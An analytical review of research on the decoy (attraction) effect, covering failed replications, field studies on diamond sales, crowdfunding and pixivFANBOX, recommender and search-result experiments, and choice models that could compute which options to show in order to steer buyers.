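Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 succeeded, fewer than they would have expected given the statistical power of their studies. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024), in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, break these attempts down by format. The effect was significant in 24 percent of the 37 scenarios that used only numbers, and in 4 percent of the 54 that used pictures or verbal descriptions, which is no better than chance. The effect was therefore not dependable even when scenarios used only numbers.

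Simonson and Tversky's pen experiment also failed to replicate. The 10-point gain they reported for the Cross pen was only marginally significant. When Frederick and colleagues repeated the experiment with 518 picnickers, the pen's share fell slightly under both wordings of the question. However, the picnickers' choices were hypothetical, while some of the original participants received the option they picked.

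### The replies from Huber and Simonson

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of the failed studies had tested the decoy effect outside its limits. The effect may fail when people already strongly prefer one of the main options, don't notice that the decoy is inferior, or like or dislike the decoy too much. It may also fail when people differ in how much they care about each attribute.

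Simonson's reply, as described by Lee (2014) in an article for Stanford's business school, focused mainly on whether people notice dominance. Shoppers who judge televisions by looking at their pictures may not notice that one set is better than another in every way. He offered a study of paper shredders as evidence that the effect is real. When people chose between a $74.54 model that shreds ten sheets at a time and a $56.95 model that shreds seven, 21 percent chose the more expensive one. Its share rose to 36 percent when the menu also included a third shredder that was even more expensive but less capable. But the shredders differ in price and sheet count, which are both numbers, so the result doesn't address the criticism that the effect depends on numerical descriptions.

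The replies fit many of the 19 realistic studies, where some decoys attracted buyers and others were disgusting, but they don't fit the two gamble studies. At most 2 percent of people picked the decoy in those, whether they saw wheels or numbers, so nearly everyone seems to have recognized that it was inferior. Researchers can also explain away any failure if they list the exceptions after seeing the results. Rath and colleagues take a better approach by first offering the options in pairs, which shows whether a decoy meets the conditions before anyone tests its effect.

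A later paper, *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023), distinguishes quantitative from qualitative visual attributes rather than numbers from pictures. A picture can show a quantity, such as the size of a portion, or a difference in kind, such as an ocean view against a view of apartments. Comparing sizes should make it easier to see that one option is inferior. But this isn't always enough, since the wheels displayed a quantity and still produced no effect.

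A 2016 meta-analysis by Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha covers *extremeness aversion*, the tendency to avoid the ends of a range and choose a middle option. According to Kato and colleagues, it found that context effects are stronger for durable goods and for goods that people buy for use rather than pleasure. If so, results for toasters or paper shredders may overstate the effect that a seller of drinks or sweets can expect. The 2014 dispute was mainly about dominated decoys, so we can't use it to judge how well a good-better-best menu works.

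### Evidence from shops and websites

Castillo gave people real incentives in a laboratory, which might make them choose more carefully, and still found an attraction effect, though a smaller one than earlier researchers had reported. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) measured the effect in money and found that people preferred the target until it cost 8 percent more than the competitor. This suggests that a decoy can help a seller support a modest price difference but not a large one.

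The earliest evidence from a shop comes from Doyle and colleagues, who ran a study in a UK grocery store in the 1990s. *Testing the asymmetric dominance effect and its explanations* reports that they used a well-chosen third option to raise sales of the less popular brand of baked beans. The study was more realistic than a questionnaire because shoppers were buying food they meant to eat, but it covered one product in one store, so it is a poor guide to how large the effect would be elsewhere.

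Wu found a larger natural test while shopping for an engagement ring. On websites that list thousands of diamonds, prices change constantly, and a better diamond sometimes costs less than a worse one. UBC Sauder gives the example of a 1.05-carat diamond at $9,500 listed alongside a one-carat diamond at $10,000. The more expensive stone is an accidental decoy for the cheaper one. Diamonds suit this kind of study because buyers can compare them by carat weight, cut, color and clarity, without being influenced by brands or packaging.

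*Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (Wu and Cosguner, 2020) analyzes diamond sales at a large online jewelry retailer. It uses a *hazard model*, which estimates how likely a diamond is to sell at a given time if it hasn't sold yet. The model separates the chance that buyers notice one diamond dominates another from the increase in sales when they do. The paper estimates that buyers notice only 11 to 25 percent of the time, but that noticing makes the dominating diamond 1.8 to 3.2 times as likely to sell at any given moment. It estimates that this raises the retailer's gross profit by 14.3 percent.

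The effect across all buyers is much smaller than the increase of up to 220 percent among those who notice dominance. As a rough estimate, if a fraction p of buyers notice and their sale rate is h times that of other buyers, the average rate rises by p × (h − 1). According to UBC Sauder, buyers of cheaper diamonds are more likely to notice dominance but less likely to act on it, so the higher share who notice goes with the smaller multiplier. Pairing 25 percent with 1.8 gives an average increase of 20 percent, and pairing 11 percent with 3.2 gives 24 percent.

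This evidence is strong because buyers were spending thousands of dollars, but nobody placed the decoys at random. A diamond that costs less than a slightly worse one is also a good deal compared with many others, so it might sell quickly even if buyers never saw the worse one. The estimates therefore depend on how well the model separates the effect of that one comparison from the effect of good value in general. The retailer also didn't necessarily harm buyers. Someone set on a one-carat diamond who found a larger one for less did well, though someone who had planned to spend $3,000 may have bought more than she needed.

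Crowdfunding gives researchers more control, because a project's creator writes the whole menu of rewards. *Adding a 'decoy option' may give extra boost to crowdfunding* describes eight experiments that Markus Weinmann, Abhay Mishra and colleagues ran with about 4,000 participants. In one, people considered supporting an imaginary music album. They could pledge $3 for five songs or $10 for twelve, and about 60 percent chose the cheaper reward. When the menu also offered ten songs for $10, more than 70 percent chose the twelve songs.

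The researchers then replaced the numbers of songs with a cheap digital download and a more expensive CD that came with a download. The decoy was the CD alone, at the same price as the CD with the download, which is the same structure as *The Economist*'s offer. Most people preferred the cheap download without the decoy, but most preferred the more expensive reward when the decoy was included. So a decoy can work when it lacks an item rather than having a lower number, perhaps because it is so plainly worse. It is unclear why the subscription offer didn't have the same effect on Boston picnickers.

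In the eight experiments, 19 to 28 percent of choices shifted to the more expensive reward. One experiment was a real Kickstarter campaign for a Swiss watchmaker, but others used imaginary projects, so the range mostly describes what people say they would choose. The journal has retracted a 2019 study in which Li and colleagues reported that a decoy had improved hand hygiene, so that study shouldn't count as evidence that decoys work.

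### The pixivFANBOX experiment

Kato and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay monthly fees to illustrators and other creators. In their example, a creator offers one reward for 300 yen a month and a better one for 500. The decoy plan costs 1,000 yen and provides the same reward as the 500-yen plan. It is a worse deal, but a devoted fan might choose it to give the creator more money. Adding it could therefore raise sales without any attraction effect.

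The researchers couldn't make creators add a decoy plan, so in November and December 2022 they emailed a random 7,584 of the 8,578 eligible creators to encourage them to add one. Only 4.4 percent of those emailed did so, compared with 0.9 percent of the other 994.

Kato and colleagues say they excluded from their analysis 4,210 creators who had no sales before or after the emails. That should leave 4,368 creators, but they analyzed 3,952. Excluding creators because of their later sales can also undo the benefits of randomization, though the damage may be small here, since 46 percent of the emailed group and 47 percent of the other group remained.

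A direct comparison of the two groups would show the effect of receiving the emails. To estimate the effect of adding a decoy plan, the researchers used a method that amounts to this calculation:

effect of a decoy plan = difference in average log sales between the groups / (0.044 − 0.009)

Dividing by 0.035 multiplies any difference between the groups by about 29, including differences due to chance. The calculation is valid if the emails changed sales only by leading creators to add decoy plans. If the emails also prompted some creators to post more work or promote their existing plans, the calculation counts those extra sales as an effect of the decoys.

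The main estimate, for creators whose earlier sales were in the middle half, was an increase of 5.75 in the natural logarithm of sales. This means sales were multiplied by e^5.75, or about 314, though Kato and colleagues interpret it as a 5.7 percent increase. The standard error is 2.044, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a factor of about 6 to one of about 17,000. The estimates for the lowest and highest quarters were not significant, and the estimate for all creators narrowly missed significance at the 5 percent level.

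It isn't credible that a decoy plan multiplied anyone's typical sales by 300. If creators in the middle group added decoy plans at the overall rates, reversing the calculation gives a more believable difference between the two groups of about 5.75 × 0.035 = 0.20 in log sales, or 22 percent. It is hard to see how all of that difference could come from the 3.5 percent of creators whom the emails persuaded to add a plan.

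Another problem is that the gain appears to have come from additional subscribers, while an attraction effect should raise the average price by moving people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen plan. Sales equal the number of subscribers multiplied by the average price each one pays. In the middle group, the estimate for subscribers was 6.30, and the estimate for price per subscriber was −0.55, which was not significantly different from zero. Moving people to the 500-yen plan could raise sales on the example menu by at most 67 percent, and only if every subscriber had started on the cheaper plan. To add subscribers, the decoy would have to attract people who would otherwise have bought nothing. When Frederick and colleagues let picnickers decline the *Economist* subscriptions, 48 percent declined whether or not the decoy was present.

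Kato and colleagues also estimated how a decoy plan changed the average price paid by new customers who chose one of the two original plans. In the middle group, the estimate was an increase of 1.35 on the log scale, which means the price almost quadrupled. An attraction effect would raise the price, but an increase this large is impossible on a menu with plans at 300 and 500 yen. It was also the only one of four such estimates that was significant, and it just reached the 5 percent level (p = 0.049).

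The paper's observational data are easier to believe. Log sales rose by 0.634 more for creators who added a decoy plan in the summer of 2021 than for other creators. The paper reports this as 0.6 percent, repeating its mistake with logarithms, but the correct figure is 89 percent. Both subscriber numbers and price per subscriber rose. But creators choose when to add a plan, and those whose audience is already growing may be more likely to add one.

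Data on 10,000 individual users come closer to testing the attraction effect itself. When a creator offered a decoy plan, the odds that a new customer picked the more expensive original plan over the cheaper one were 1.71 times as high. But that figure applies only to users who had paid no creators within a month. Taken at face value, the model implies an odds ratio of 1.17 for users who had paid one creator and 0.80 for those who had paid two, so the decoy would make people who support several creators less likely to choose the more expensive plan.

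Decoy plans may have helped some creators on pixivFANBOX, but the experiment doesn't establish how much, or whether the attraction effect was responsible. A better test would randomly show each new visitor a menu with or without the decoy and record what every visitor did, including leaving without subscribing.

### When a decoy is likely to work

A decoy is most likely to work when buyers have no strong preference between the target and the competitor. Mishra, one of the crowdfunding researchers, notes in *Adding a 'decoy option' may give extra boost to crowdfunding* that a decoy with a digital download won't change the mind of someone who hates reading on a screen. Buyers' budgets may also keep them from switching from a cheap product to an expensive one. The decoys in Crosetto and Gaudeul's experiment outweighed a price difference of up to 8 percent, a much smaller gap than at *The Economist*,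 where the combined subscription cost more than twice as much as online access.

The decoy should also be easy to recognize as inferior, without being so unpleasant that it puts people off similar products. Ten songs for the price of twelve and a CD without the free download both meet this condition, but a dirty window in a photograph of an apartment may not. A decoy that attracts a fair number of buyers may still make money, but the seller needs to work out the profit on all three options rather than look at the target's relative share.

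It is unclear whether careful buyers are less susceptible to decoys. Kato and colleagues review laboratory studies in which the attraction effect was stronger among people who relied on intuition and among people who had just finished a tiring mental task. This suggests that people spending their own money should be harder to influence. However, Simonson and Marini and colleagues, in separate experiments, found no sign that careful thought protects people. High prices don't reliably protect buyers either. In the diamond market, buyers in the more expensive segments were less likely to notice a decoy, but it had more influence on those who did.

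The biggest difference between a questionnaire and a large shop is probably whether people notice the decoy. Someone who sees three beers on a page can hardly miss it, while someone browsing thousands of diamonds may never see the decoy and its target together. The low detection rates in the diamond market come from decoys that arose by accident and could be pages away from their targets. A retailer that chooses what appears on each page could put the decoy beside its target.

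## Do decoys work in recommendations and search results?

A recommender system usually can't create a decoy. *The Economist* could invent a print-only subscription, but a travel site has to work with the flights that airlines schedule and price. It can still highlight one of those flights, for example by moving it to the top of the page or placing it in a special panel.

In theory, highlighting could work almost as well. If a traveler would never have scrolled down to an inferior flight, moving it to the top adds it to the options she considers. Phantom decoys also suggest that people need to see a decoy but don't need to be able to buy it. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) lists the decoy effect among the biases that recommenders should model, along with a simpler contrast effect, in which a $5 item seems cheap beside an $11 one and expensive beside a $1 one.

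Decoys may have less effect in recommendations and search results than on a seller's own price list. Some people will find the inferior option anyway, so highlighting it changes nothing for them. The existing options may not include a good decoy. Users of a website also see dozens of options that differ in many ways, and they can leave without choosing any of them.

### A panel of recommended flights

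Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2021), in *No Evidence of Attraction Effect Among Recommended Options*, tested decoys among the recommendations on a flight aggregator, a website that collects flights from airlines and travel agencies. The site recommended the cheapest flight and the fastest one above its list of results. For several months in 2019, some users saw only these two recommendations, while others also saw a third, labeled "Featured", which was a decoy whenever the search results contained one. The travel technology company Amadeus supplied the data and employed two of the five authors.

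The researchers identified decoys by price and duration. Write P and D for a flight's price and duration, with the subscript C for the cheapest flight and F for the fastest. A flight qualified as a decoy for one of them if it met these conditions:

- for the cheapest: P_C ≤ P < P_F and D ≥ D_C
- for the fastest: P ≥ P_F and D_F ≤ D < D_C

Suppose the cheapest flight costs $540 and takes 24 hours, and the fastest costs $940 and takes 14 hours. These figures are close to the averages in the experiment. A $600 flight that takes 26 hours is a decoy for the cheapest, because it is slower and more expensive but still costs less than the fastest. A $1,000 flight that takes 16 hours is a decoy for the fastest. If several flights qualified as decoys for a recommended flight, the site used the one with the closest departure time. If both recommended flights had a possible decoy, the site picked one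 of the two decoys at random.

As written, these conditions also allow a flight with the same price and duration as its target. Such a flight is a substitute for the target and could take travelers away from it. It is unclear how often this happened.

The main analysis covers 146,851 searches by 44,255 users, whom the researchers identified by browser. They couldn't see bookings, so they counted a *conversion* when someone picked a flight and followed a link to an airline or travel agency. The table's first two rows compare users with and without the decoy. The last row covers only searches in which either recommended flight could have been the target, and compares how often users picked the target and the competitor.

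| Outcome | The two rates | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| User picked any flight | 16.92% and 17.26% | 0.34 points | 0.328 |
| User picked the cheapest or fastest flight | 5.04% and 5.15% | 0.11 points | 0.617 |
| User picked the target, or the competitor | 2.03% and 2.08% | 0.05 points | 0.788 |

The paper's text and tables are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which condition, so the size of each difference is clear but its direction is not. All three differences could easily be due to chance. In another small inconsistency, the paper reports a conversion rate of 17.78 percent for all users, which is higher than the rate in either group.

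The test statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval that rules out a change in total conversions of much more than one percentage point. The comparison of target and competitor is less conclusive, despite the number of searches, because only about 4 percent of users picked either flight. Its confidence interval extends to a difference of about 0.4 percentage points, which would give the target 55 percent of the choices between the two. Rath and colleagues measured a share of 53.6 percent in their experiment with stars, so the flight experiment could have missed an attraction effect as large as theirs.

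Rafai and colleagues also report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the comparison between target and competitor, the Bayes factor favors no effect by 39 to 1. But the alternative hypothesis allowed for effects on the order of 0.7 standard deviations, far larger than would be expected from one extra recommendation, so the no-effect hypothesis could easily predict the data better.

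The researchers then divided the searches in half by the number of flights found, the time until departure, the similarity of the two recommended flights in price and in duration, and the cost of the trip. They also separated searches on phones from those on computers. Of the 36 tests on these subgroups, one was significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about two. In that test, which covered searches more than 28 days before departure, 2.26 percent of users picked the target and 1.72 percent the competitor (p = 0.028). Closer to departure, the target did slightly worse than the competitor. This result is weak, and it is the opposite of what laboratory studies suggested, which is that time pressure strengthens the attraction effect.

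### Why the flight decoys may have failed

The site listed an average of 38 flights per search, including the decoy, whether or not the decoy was highlighted. Users who read the whole list would have seen the same options in both conditions. If that explained the result, highlighting should have mattered more in longer lists, where people are more likely to miss the decoy, but it didn't. This test is limited because even the "short" lists usually contained about 20 flights, so it provides little evidence about a page with three or four.

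Another possibility is that most travelers already had a clear favorite. With the average figures above, the fastest flight saves ten hours for an extra $400, or $40 an hour. Someone who values her time at $10 or $100 an hour has an easy choice. Yet the researchers found no consistent pattern when they compared searches by how similar the recommended flights were.

Price and duration also leave out much of what travelers care about. A $1,000 flight that takes 16 hours isn't inferior to a $940 flight that takes 14 if the traveler prefers its departure time or airline. Matching departure times reduced this problem but couldn't remove it.

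Rafai and colleagues draw attention to the difference between highlighting an existing decoy and creating one. In most experiments, researchers design the decoy to have the largest possible effect, but here the site had to use whatever flight qualified. Earlier experiments on imitation shopping pages, including one with portable speakers and restaurant menus, had suggested that decoys could work online, but their participants were volunteers who knew they were in a study, and the researchers controlled the options.

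The experiment also checked whether adding a third recommendation has an effect by itself. In 54,141 searches with no suitable decoy, the site showed users in the decoy group a random flight as the third option. This didn't detectably change conversions either. Perhaps few people pay attention to any third recommendation in this kind of panel.

### When a decoy makes the recommender look bad

A poor recommendation may also affect what people think of the system that made it. *The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems* (Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt, 2023) studied this in a randomized laboratory experiment with films. Participants rated at least 20 films and then saw lists of five recommendations. Some lists were *personalized*, meaning the system used the participant's own ratings to predict which films they would like. Others contained films that the general public had rated highly.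 A note at the top explained how the system had chosen the films.

Mousavi and colleagues found that adding a decoy to a non-personalized list increased demand for the target, as in the classic experiments, but adding one to a personalized list reduced it. People with a decoy in their personalized list were also more likely to choose nothing, which the researchers attribute to a lower opinion of the recommendations and the system's reliability.

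This explanation fits the way people use recommendations. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to separate two functions of recommendations, making people aware of an item and telling them how well it suits them. The second had more influence, especially on less experienced consumers. If someone takes a personalized recommendation as evidence that she will like a film, an obviously bad suggestion gives her a reason to doubt the good ones too. A bad film on a list of popular films is weaker evidence of how well the system understands her tastes.

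The finding that decoys harm personalized lists is more secure than the finding that they help non-personalized ones. Mousavi, Bockstedt and Adamopoulos (2021) reported the same harm in an earlier account of the research, *Personalization and the Decoy Effect*, but said only that a decoy "does not hurt" a non-personalized list. The later paper adds experiments and claims a benefit. Most participants in the laboratory were around 19 years old, and choosing a film is a low-stakes decision, so the size of either effect could be quite different when people spend their own money on something expensive.

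Personalization doesn't explain the flight results. Anyone can check the labels "Cheapest" and "Fastest," and neither implies that the site knows what a particular traveler wants. If personalization alone determined whether decoys help, they should have helped in the flight panel, as they did in the non-personalized film lists. Either other differences between flights and films also matter, or the benefit is less general than the film experiment suggests.

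### Accidental decoys on shopping sites

Online stores' pages can contain decoys that the stores didn't plan. Mo, Matsumoto and colleagues (2022), in *Decoy Effect of Recommendation Systems on Real E-commerce Websites*, looked for decoys among computer monitors on Amazon's Japanese and Australian sites and on JD.com, a Chinese store.

The researchers first asked 27 students to shop for a monitor and recorded which products they clicked. Consecutive clicks landed in the same row of the page 11 to 14 percent of the time, compared with the 2 to 3 percent expected from random clicking across three pages. The researchers conclude that people compare products within a row, but the clicks are only indirect evidence, because someone working down a page from the top will often click on neighboring products without comparing them.

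Next, they collected the top 100 monitors from each site every day for 30 days and checked each row for a monitor that was inferior to another one beside it. They found an average of 4.6 such rows a day on Amazon Japan, 4.7 on Amazon Australia and 11.4 on JD.com. Amazon showed four monitors per row and JD.com five, so these were nearly a fifth of Amazon's rows and more than half of JD.com's. But the rule as written also counts a monitor that is inferior to everything else in its row, which isn't asymmetric dominance.

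To test whether these rows influenced choices, Mo and colleagues rebuilt them on imitation websites and asked another 20 students to pick a monitor from each. One version contained the original row, and the other replaced the decoy with an ordinary monitor. The students picked the decoys only 5 to 7 percent of the time. They chose both targets and competitors less often when the ordinary monitor appeared, but the drop for targets was about 2 times the drop for competitors on Amazon Japan, 5 times on Amazon Australia and 4 times on JD.com.

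An attraction effect would produce this pattern, but the experiment is weak evidence for one. Every student saw the rows without decoys first and the original rows afterward, so practice or boredom could have changed their choices. The researchers also replaced a bad product with a usable one instead of removing it, and the usable one attracted buyers. They report no significance tests for the difference between targets and competitors.

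The study is more useful for showing how often a store's ordinary listings put one product beside a slightly better one. A system designed to steer people would therefore have plenty of potential decoys. In the flight experiment, the site took every featured flight from its own search results, so Mo and colleagues are wrong to object that the added flights might not have existed.

### Decoys among search results

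Search results can also contain something like a decoy. For example, one web page about a medical treatment might answer the user's question while another covers the same material badly. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) call the worse page a decoy for the better one if the two have similar text, they appear within five places of each other, and outside assessors judged the worse page much less relevant.

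The researchers looked for such pairs in records from three laboratory studies in China, in which a total of 103 participants had used commercial search engines. They compared pages with a decoy nearby to similar pages without one. In two of the three datasets, the raw click rates did not differ significantly. After adjusting for a page's position in the results, the task and the individual user, they found that pages with a decoy had higher odds of being clicked in all three datasets, by factors of about 1.4, 1.2 and 2.4.

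Pages with decoys also had higher average usefulness scores, but the researchers counted every page that nobody clicked as zero. More clicks would raise the average even if readers thought no better of the pages they opened.

A more serious problem is that the regression doesn't include relevance. To count as a target, a page has to be much more relevant than a neighbor, so it can't be among the least relevant pages. The comparison pages could be up to two levels less relevant than their matched targets, on scales with only four or five levels. People may have clicked more on the targets because they were more relevant. Searchers can also open as many results as they like, so extra clicks on one page need not come at the expense of another, whereas a shopper choosing one beer has to pass up the others.

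In the dataset with the largest effect, Chen and colleagues found that a decoy roughly tripled the odds of a click in easier tasks and made almost no difference in harder ones. They suggest that difficult tasks make people think more carefully. But there were only six tasks, three in each group, so another difference between the topics could explain the result. Participants who knew less about a topic gave higher usefulness scores to pages with decoys, although their clicks were not significantly different.

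The same paper proposes a way to measure how vulnerable a ranking is to decoys. Simply counting decoy pairs doesn't work well, because a search engine could get a perfect score by returning nothing useful. The researchers compared six retrieval systems on 97 standard search topics. SPLADE++, one of the more effective systems, returned the most pairs on one set of topics. A likely reason is that it found more highly relevant pages, each of which could become a target. BM25, an older method, returned the fewest pairs near the top of its results, probably because it found fewer relevant pages.

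Their measure, DEJA-VU (short for Decoy Judgement and Assessment Vulnerability), therefore gives a system a higher score for returning highly relevant pages and a lower score for returning decoy pairs. SPLADE++ and a system called TCT-ColBERT scored well, especially near the top of the results. Engineers can calculate the measure without running an experiment on users, but it counts opportunities for a decoy effect rather than changes in what searchers do. The evidence that these pairs change searchers' behavior comes from the regressions above. Because the score combines relevance and decoys, it is also hard to tell whether a system did well by avoiding decoys or by finding better pages.

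### Logs and experiments

Records of what people clicked or bought are much easier to obtain than experiments, but a recommender's own logs are particularly poor evidence about context effects because the system chose what to show each person partly by predicting what that person wanted. Suppose a travel site shows expensive hotels to people looking for luxury and cheap hotels to people looking for a bargain, and everyone books a hotel from the page they see. An analyst who compares the two pages could conclude that seeing mostly expensive hotels makes people choose expensive ones, even if each person would have made the same choice from any page.

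*Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020) illustrates the difference between random and selected menus. In a survey about sushi, oily items became less appealing when the menu contained many of them. The paper tentatively treats this pattern as causal because the researchers had assigned the choice sets at random. It also found several strong context effects in Expedia hotel searches, but it doesn't claim they are causal, because users' preferences may have influenced which hotels Expedia showed.

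*Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) tries to correct for this. It gives each observation a weight of

1 / P(S | user)

where P(S | user) is the estimated probability that the site would show choice set S to that kind of user. A luxury traveler who happened to see a page of budget hotels therefore counts for more than one who saw what the site usually shows such people. With these weights, the strong effects of other hotels' prices became smaller but didn't disappear. Some of the original pattern was thus a product of Expedia's selection. The rest could be a real context effect, or it could reflect things that Expedia knew about its users and the estimate left out.

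For these reasons, the flight and film experiments deserve more weight than the search study. The comparison of monitors falls in between, because the researchers controlled what people saw but not the effects of order.

### What a steering system could gain

A platform that can only highlight existing options has little reason to rely on decoys. Even the largest effect that fits the flight data would have moved about one user in 500 to the target, because so few people picked a recommended flight. A very large platform might still find that worthwhile, but the decoy takes up space that could go to something people want to buy. Larger recommendation sets can also reduce purchases, partly because they discourage people from starting to search, according to a field experiment by Long and colleagues described in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026).

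The film experiment suggests that a decoy works better in a list labeled "popular" than in one labeled "chosen for you", where it could reduce both the target's sales and trust in later recommendations. This limits one of the more worrying possibilities, that a system could use detailed knowledge of a person to design a decoy just for her. Such a decoy may work only if she doesn't think of the list as personal.

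Platforms that can change prices or create products have more ways to use decoys, so Rafai and colleagues suggest that decoys are better suited to producers and resellers than to search engines and marketplaces. But a marketplace may also sell its own brands or, like pixivFANBOX, encourage its sellers to add another tier. A store that sells monitors might get more from highlighting than the flight site did, because buyers can compare monitors on a few standard attributes, as they do diamonds.

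Average results could also hide groups of people who respond differently. Rafai and colleagues saw a reversed decoy effect in their data, though they don't claim it is real. They describe how, if it is, a site that wanted to promote faster flights might use decoys for the fastest flight when departure was more than a month away and decoys for the cheapest when it was sooner. A system that searched its own records for such groups would find many that existed only by chance, and would have to test each one again on new users to rule these out.

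## How could a system calculate which options to show in order to steer a choice?

To place decoys deliberately, a store has to predict what people will pick from menus it has never shown them. The usual tool is the *multinomial logit model*, or logit, a version of Luce's model. It is a random utility model in which each option x has an own value u(x), the same on every menu, plus some random variation. With a suitable distribution for the random part, the probability that a person picks x from choice set S is

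P(x; S) = exp(u(x)) / Σ_{y ∈ S} exp(u(y))

Suppose a store makes a profit of 10 on blender A and 30 on the more expensive blender B. The blenders' own values are 0.5 and 0, so 62.2 percent of buyers pick A and 37.8 percent pick B. The store could also list blender D, which has the same price and profit as B but is plainly worse, with an own value of −3.

Under logit, listing D only adds a positive term to the denominator. B's share falls to 37.1 percent, and its ratio to A's share stays the same. B's share would fall and the ratio would stay the same with any other numbers too, so a program that uses logit to maximize B's share will always leave D out.

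The program might still list D to make money. If the store earns an average of R per buyer, and a new option with profit m_D takes a share d′, the average becomes (1 − d′) × R + d′ × m_D. Listing D therefore raises the average if m_D is greater than R. In this example, the average rises from 17.55 to 17.78. The whole gain comes from people who buy D itself, like the survey respondents who picked the worse *Economist* subscription.

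A bad product can also help B by filling a slot that a better product could have had. If the third slot on a three-slot page holds a blender as good as B, B's share is only 27.4 percent, which is lower than when D fills that slot. *A Model of Competitive Assortment Planning Algorithm* (2023) describes a platform that replaces a good product in a ranked list with a low-scoring one, which makes people more likely to buy the product below it. The original list earns more, so the paper treats the swap as a possible sign of collusion. Logit can explain this kind of steering, but it also implies that an empty slot would help B even more than D does.

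### Letting options affect each other

The most flexible alternative to logit gives every option a separate value on every possible menu. For 20 products, this takes more than 9.4 million numbers, and choices from one menu reveal nothing about any other. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, looked for something in between. They broke down an option's value on a menu into its own value, the effect of each other option, the effect of each pair of other options, and so on. Then they kept only the own value and the effects of single options:

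u(x | S) = u(x) + Σ_{z ∈ S, z ≠ x} p(z, x)

P(x; S) = exp(u(x | S)) / Σ_{y ∈ S} exp(u(y | S))

Here p(z, x) is the *pull* of z on x, which can be positive or negative. If every pull is zero, the formula reduces to logit. For 20 products, the model has 379 adjustable numbers, compared with 19 for logit. It keeps the number this low by assuming that pulls add up, so D helps B by the same amount whatever else is on the page.

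Now suppose D has a pull of 0.8 on B and there are no other pulls.

| Menu and model | A's share | B's share | D's share | Profit per buyer | Average own value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, either model | 62.2% | 37.8% | – | 17.55 | 0.31 |
| A, B and D, logit | 61.1% | 37.1% | 1.8% | 17.78 | 0.25 |
| A, B and D, with the pull | 42.0% | 56.7% | 1.3% | 21.60 | 0.17 |

B overtakes A, and profit rises by 23 percent, although hardly anyone buys D. Even if the store earned nothing on D, it would make a profit of 21.22 per buyer. A program that maximizes profit under this model would therefore list D, even if it had no built-in concept of a decoy.

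B's share rises whenever the pull is greater than ln(1 + exp(u(D) − u(A))), which is only 0.03 in this example. The fewer people want D, the lower this threshold is. The assumed pull of 0.8 is generous, because it raises B's share by 19 percentage points, while the average gain in the Duke experiment was 7. The 53.6 percent share that Rath and colleagues measured with stars corresponds to a pull of about 0.14, which would raise profit to about 18.4.

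If own value measures a buyer's welfare, buyers appear to lose from the decoy, since the average own value of what they buy falls from 0.31 to 0.17 (last column of the table). But if people learn something true about B from D, the extra 0.8 belongs in B's value to them, and the average rises to 0.63. These averages omit the random part of each person's value, which is the only reason anyone picks B when D is absent.

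Choices can't settle this question, because different combinations of own values and pulls fit them equally well. If D lowers A by 0.8 instead of raising B, and D's own value is −3.8 instead of −3, every share on every menu stays the same.

Seshadri and colleagues tested their model on two surveys of how people around San Francisco travel, with 5,029 choices about getting to work and 3,157 about going shopping. They strongly rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives (p = 10⁻⁷). Their model predicted held-out choices better than logit did, and better than mixtures of several logit models, which represent groups with different fixed tastes. But as in the Expedia data, nobody assigned the menus at random, so some of the apparent effects of one option on another's appeal may reflect differences between the people who had each menu.

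### Searching for the best additions

Once a store has estimates of the pulls, it must still find the best menu. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, studied this search as a mathematical problem. The problem starts with base options that everyone sees, a list of options that could be added, and one or more groups of people, each with its own values and pulls. In the *promotion problem*, the goal is to add options that make a chosen target the favorite base option of as many groups as possible.

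Under logit, adding options never changes how a group ranks the base options, so there is nothing to search for. With pulls, the problem is easy if there is a single group and the target has only one competitor. The solution is then to add every option that helps the target more than it helps the competitor.

With a third base option, the problem becomes *NP-hard*, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. Tomlinson and Benson prove this with an example in which the target trails one rival and leads another. The possible additions are perfect decoys, meaning nobody would pick them. Each one raises the target's value, but raises the trailing rival's by twice as much. Suppose the additions raise the target's value by 3, 5 and 8, and the target needs to gain exactly 11. Adding the 3 and the 8 works. With only the 8, the target doesn't catch the leader, and with the 5 and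 the 8, the other rival overtakes it. Choosing the decoys therefore requires finding numbers in a list that add up to an exact total, which is a well-known hard problem when the list is long.

Tomlinson and Benson find it encouraging that the best possible manipulation is hard to compute, but this difficulty offers little protection in practice. The calculation is easy for a store that wants to move people from one product to another. Even with many rival products, a store with room for one or two additions can check every possibility, since 1,000 candidates form only 499,500 pairs.

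For larger searches, Tomlinson and Benson developed an approximate method that builds sets of additions one option at a time. When two sets would have nearly the same effect on everyone, it keeps only one. For the model with pulls, they can guarantee its accuracy only if the additions don't affect each other.

They tested promotion on records of 97,009 customers of the insurer Allstate, each of whom had looked at several policies before buying one. They grouped the policies into 24 types and estimated separate values and pulls for homeowners and other customers. For every pair of policies, they tried to make the less popular one the favorite by adding some of the other 22. They checked all 4.2 million combinations and found that this was possible for 252 of the 276 pairs. The approximate method solved all 252 at its finer settings and missed between 2 and 26 at the coarsest ones. A simpler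 method, which keeps adding whichever single policy helps most, failed in 37 percent of the solvable cases.

According to the fitted model, the right additions could reverse the order of almost any two policies. But Tomlinson and Benson didn't show the new menus to any customers. Customers had also chosen which policies to look at, so the estimated pulls may partly reflect their interests. And a promotion counted as successful when the target beat the other policy in its pair, even if most people would have bought one of the additions instead.

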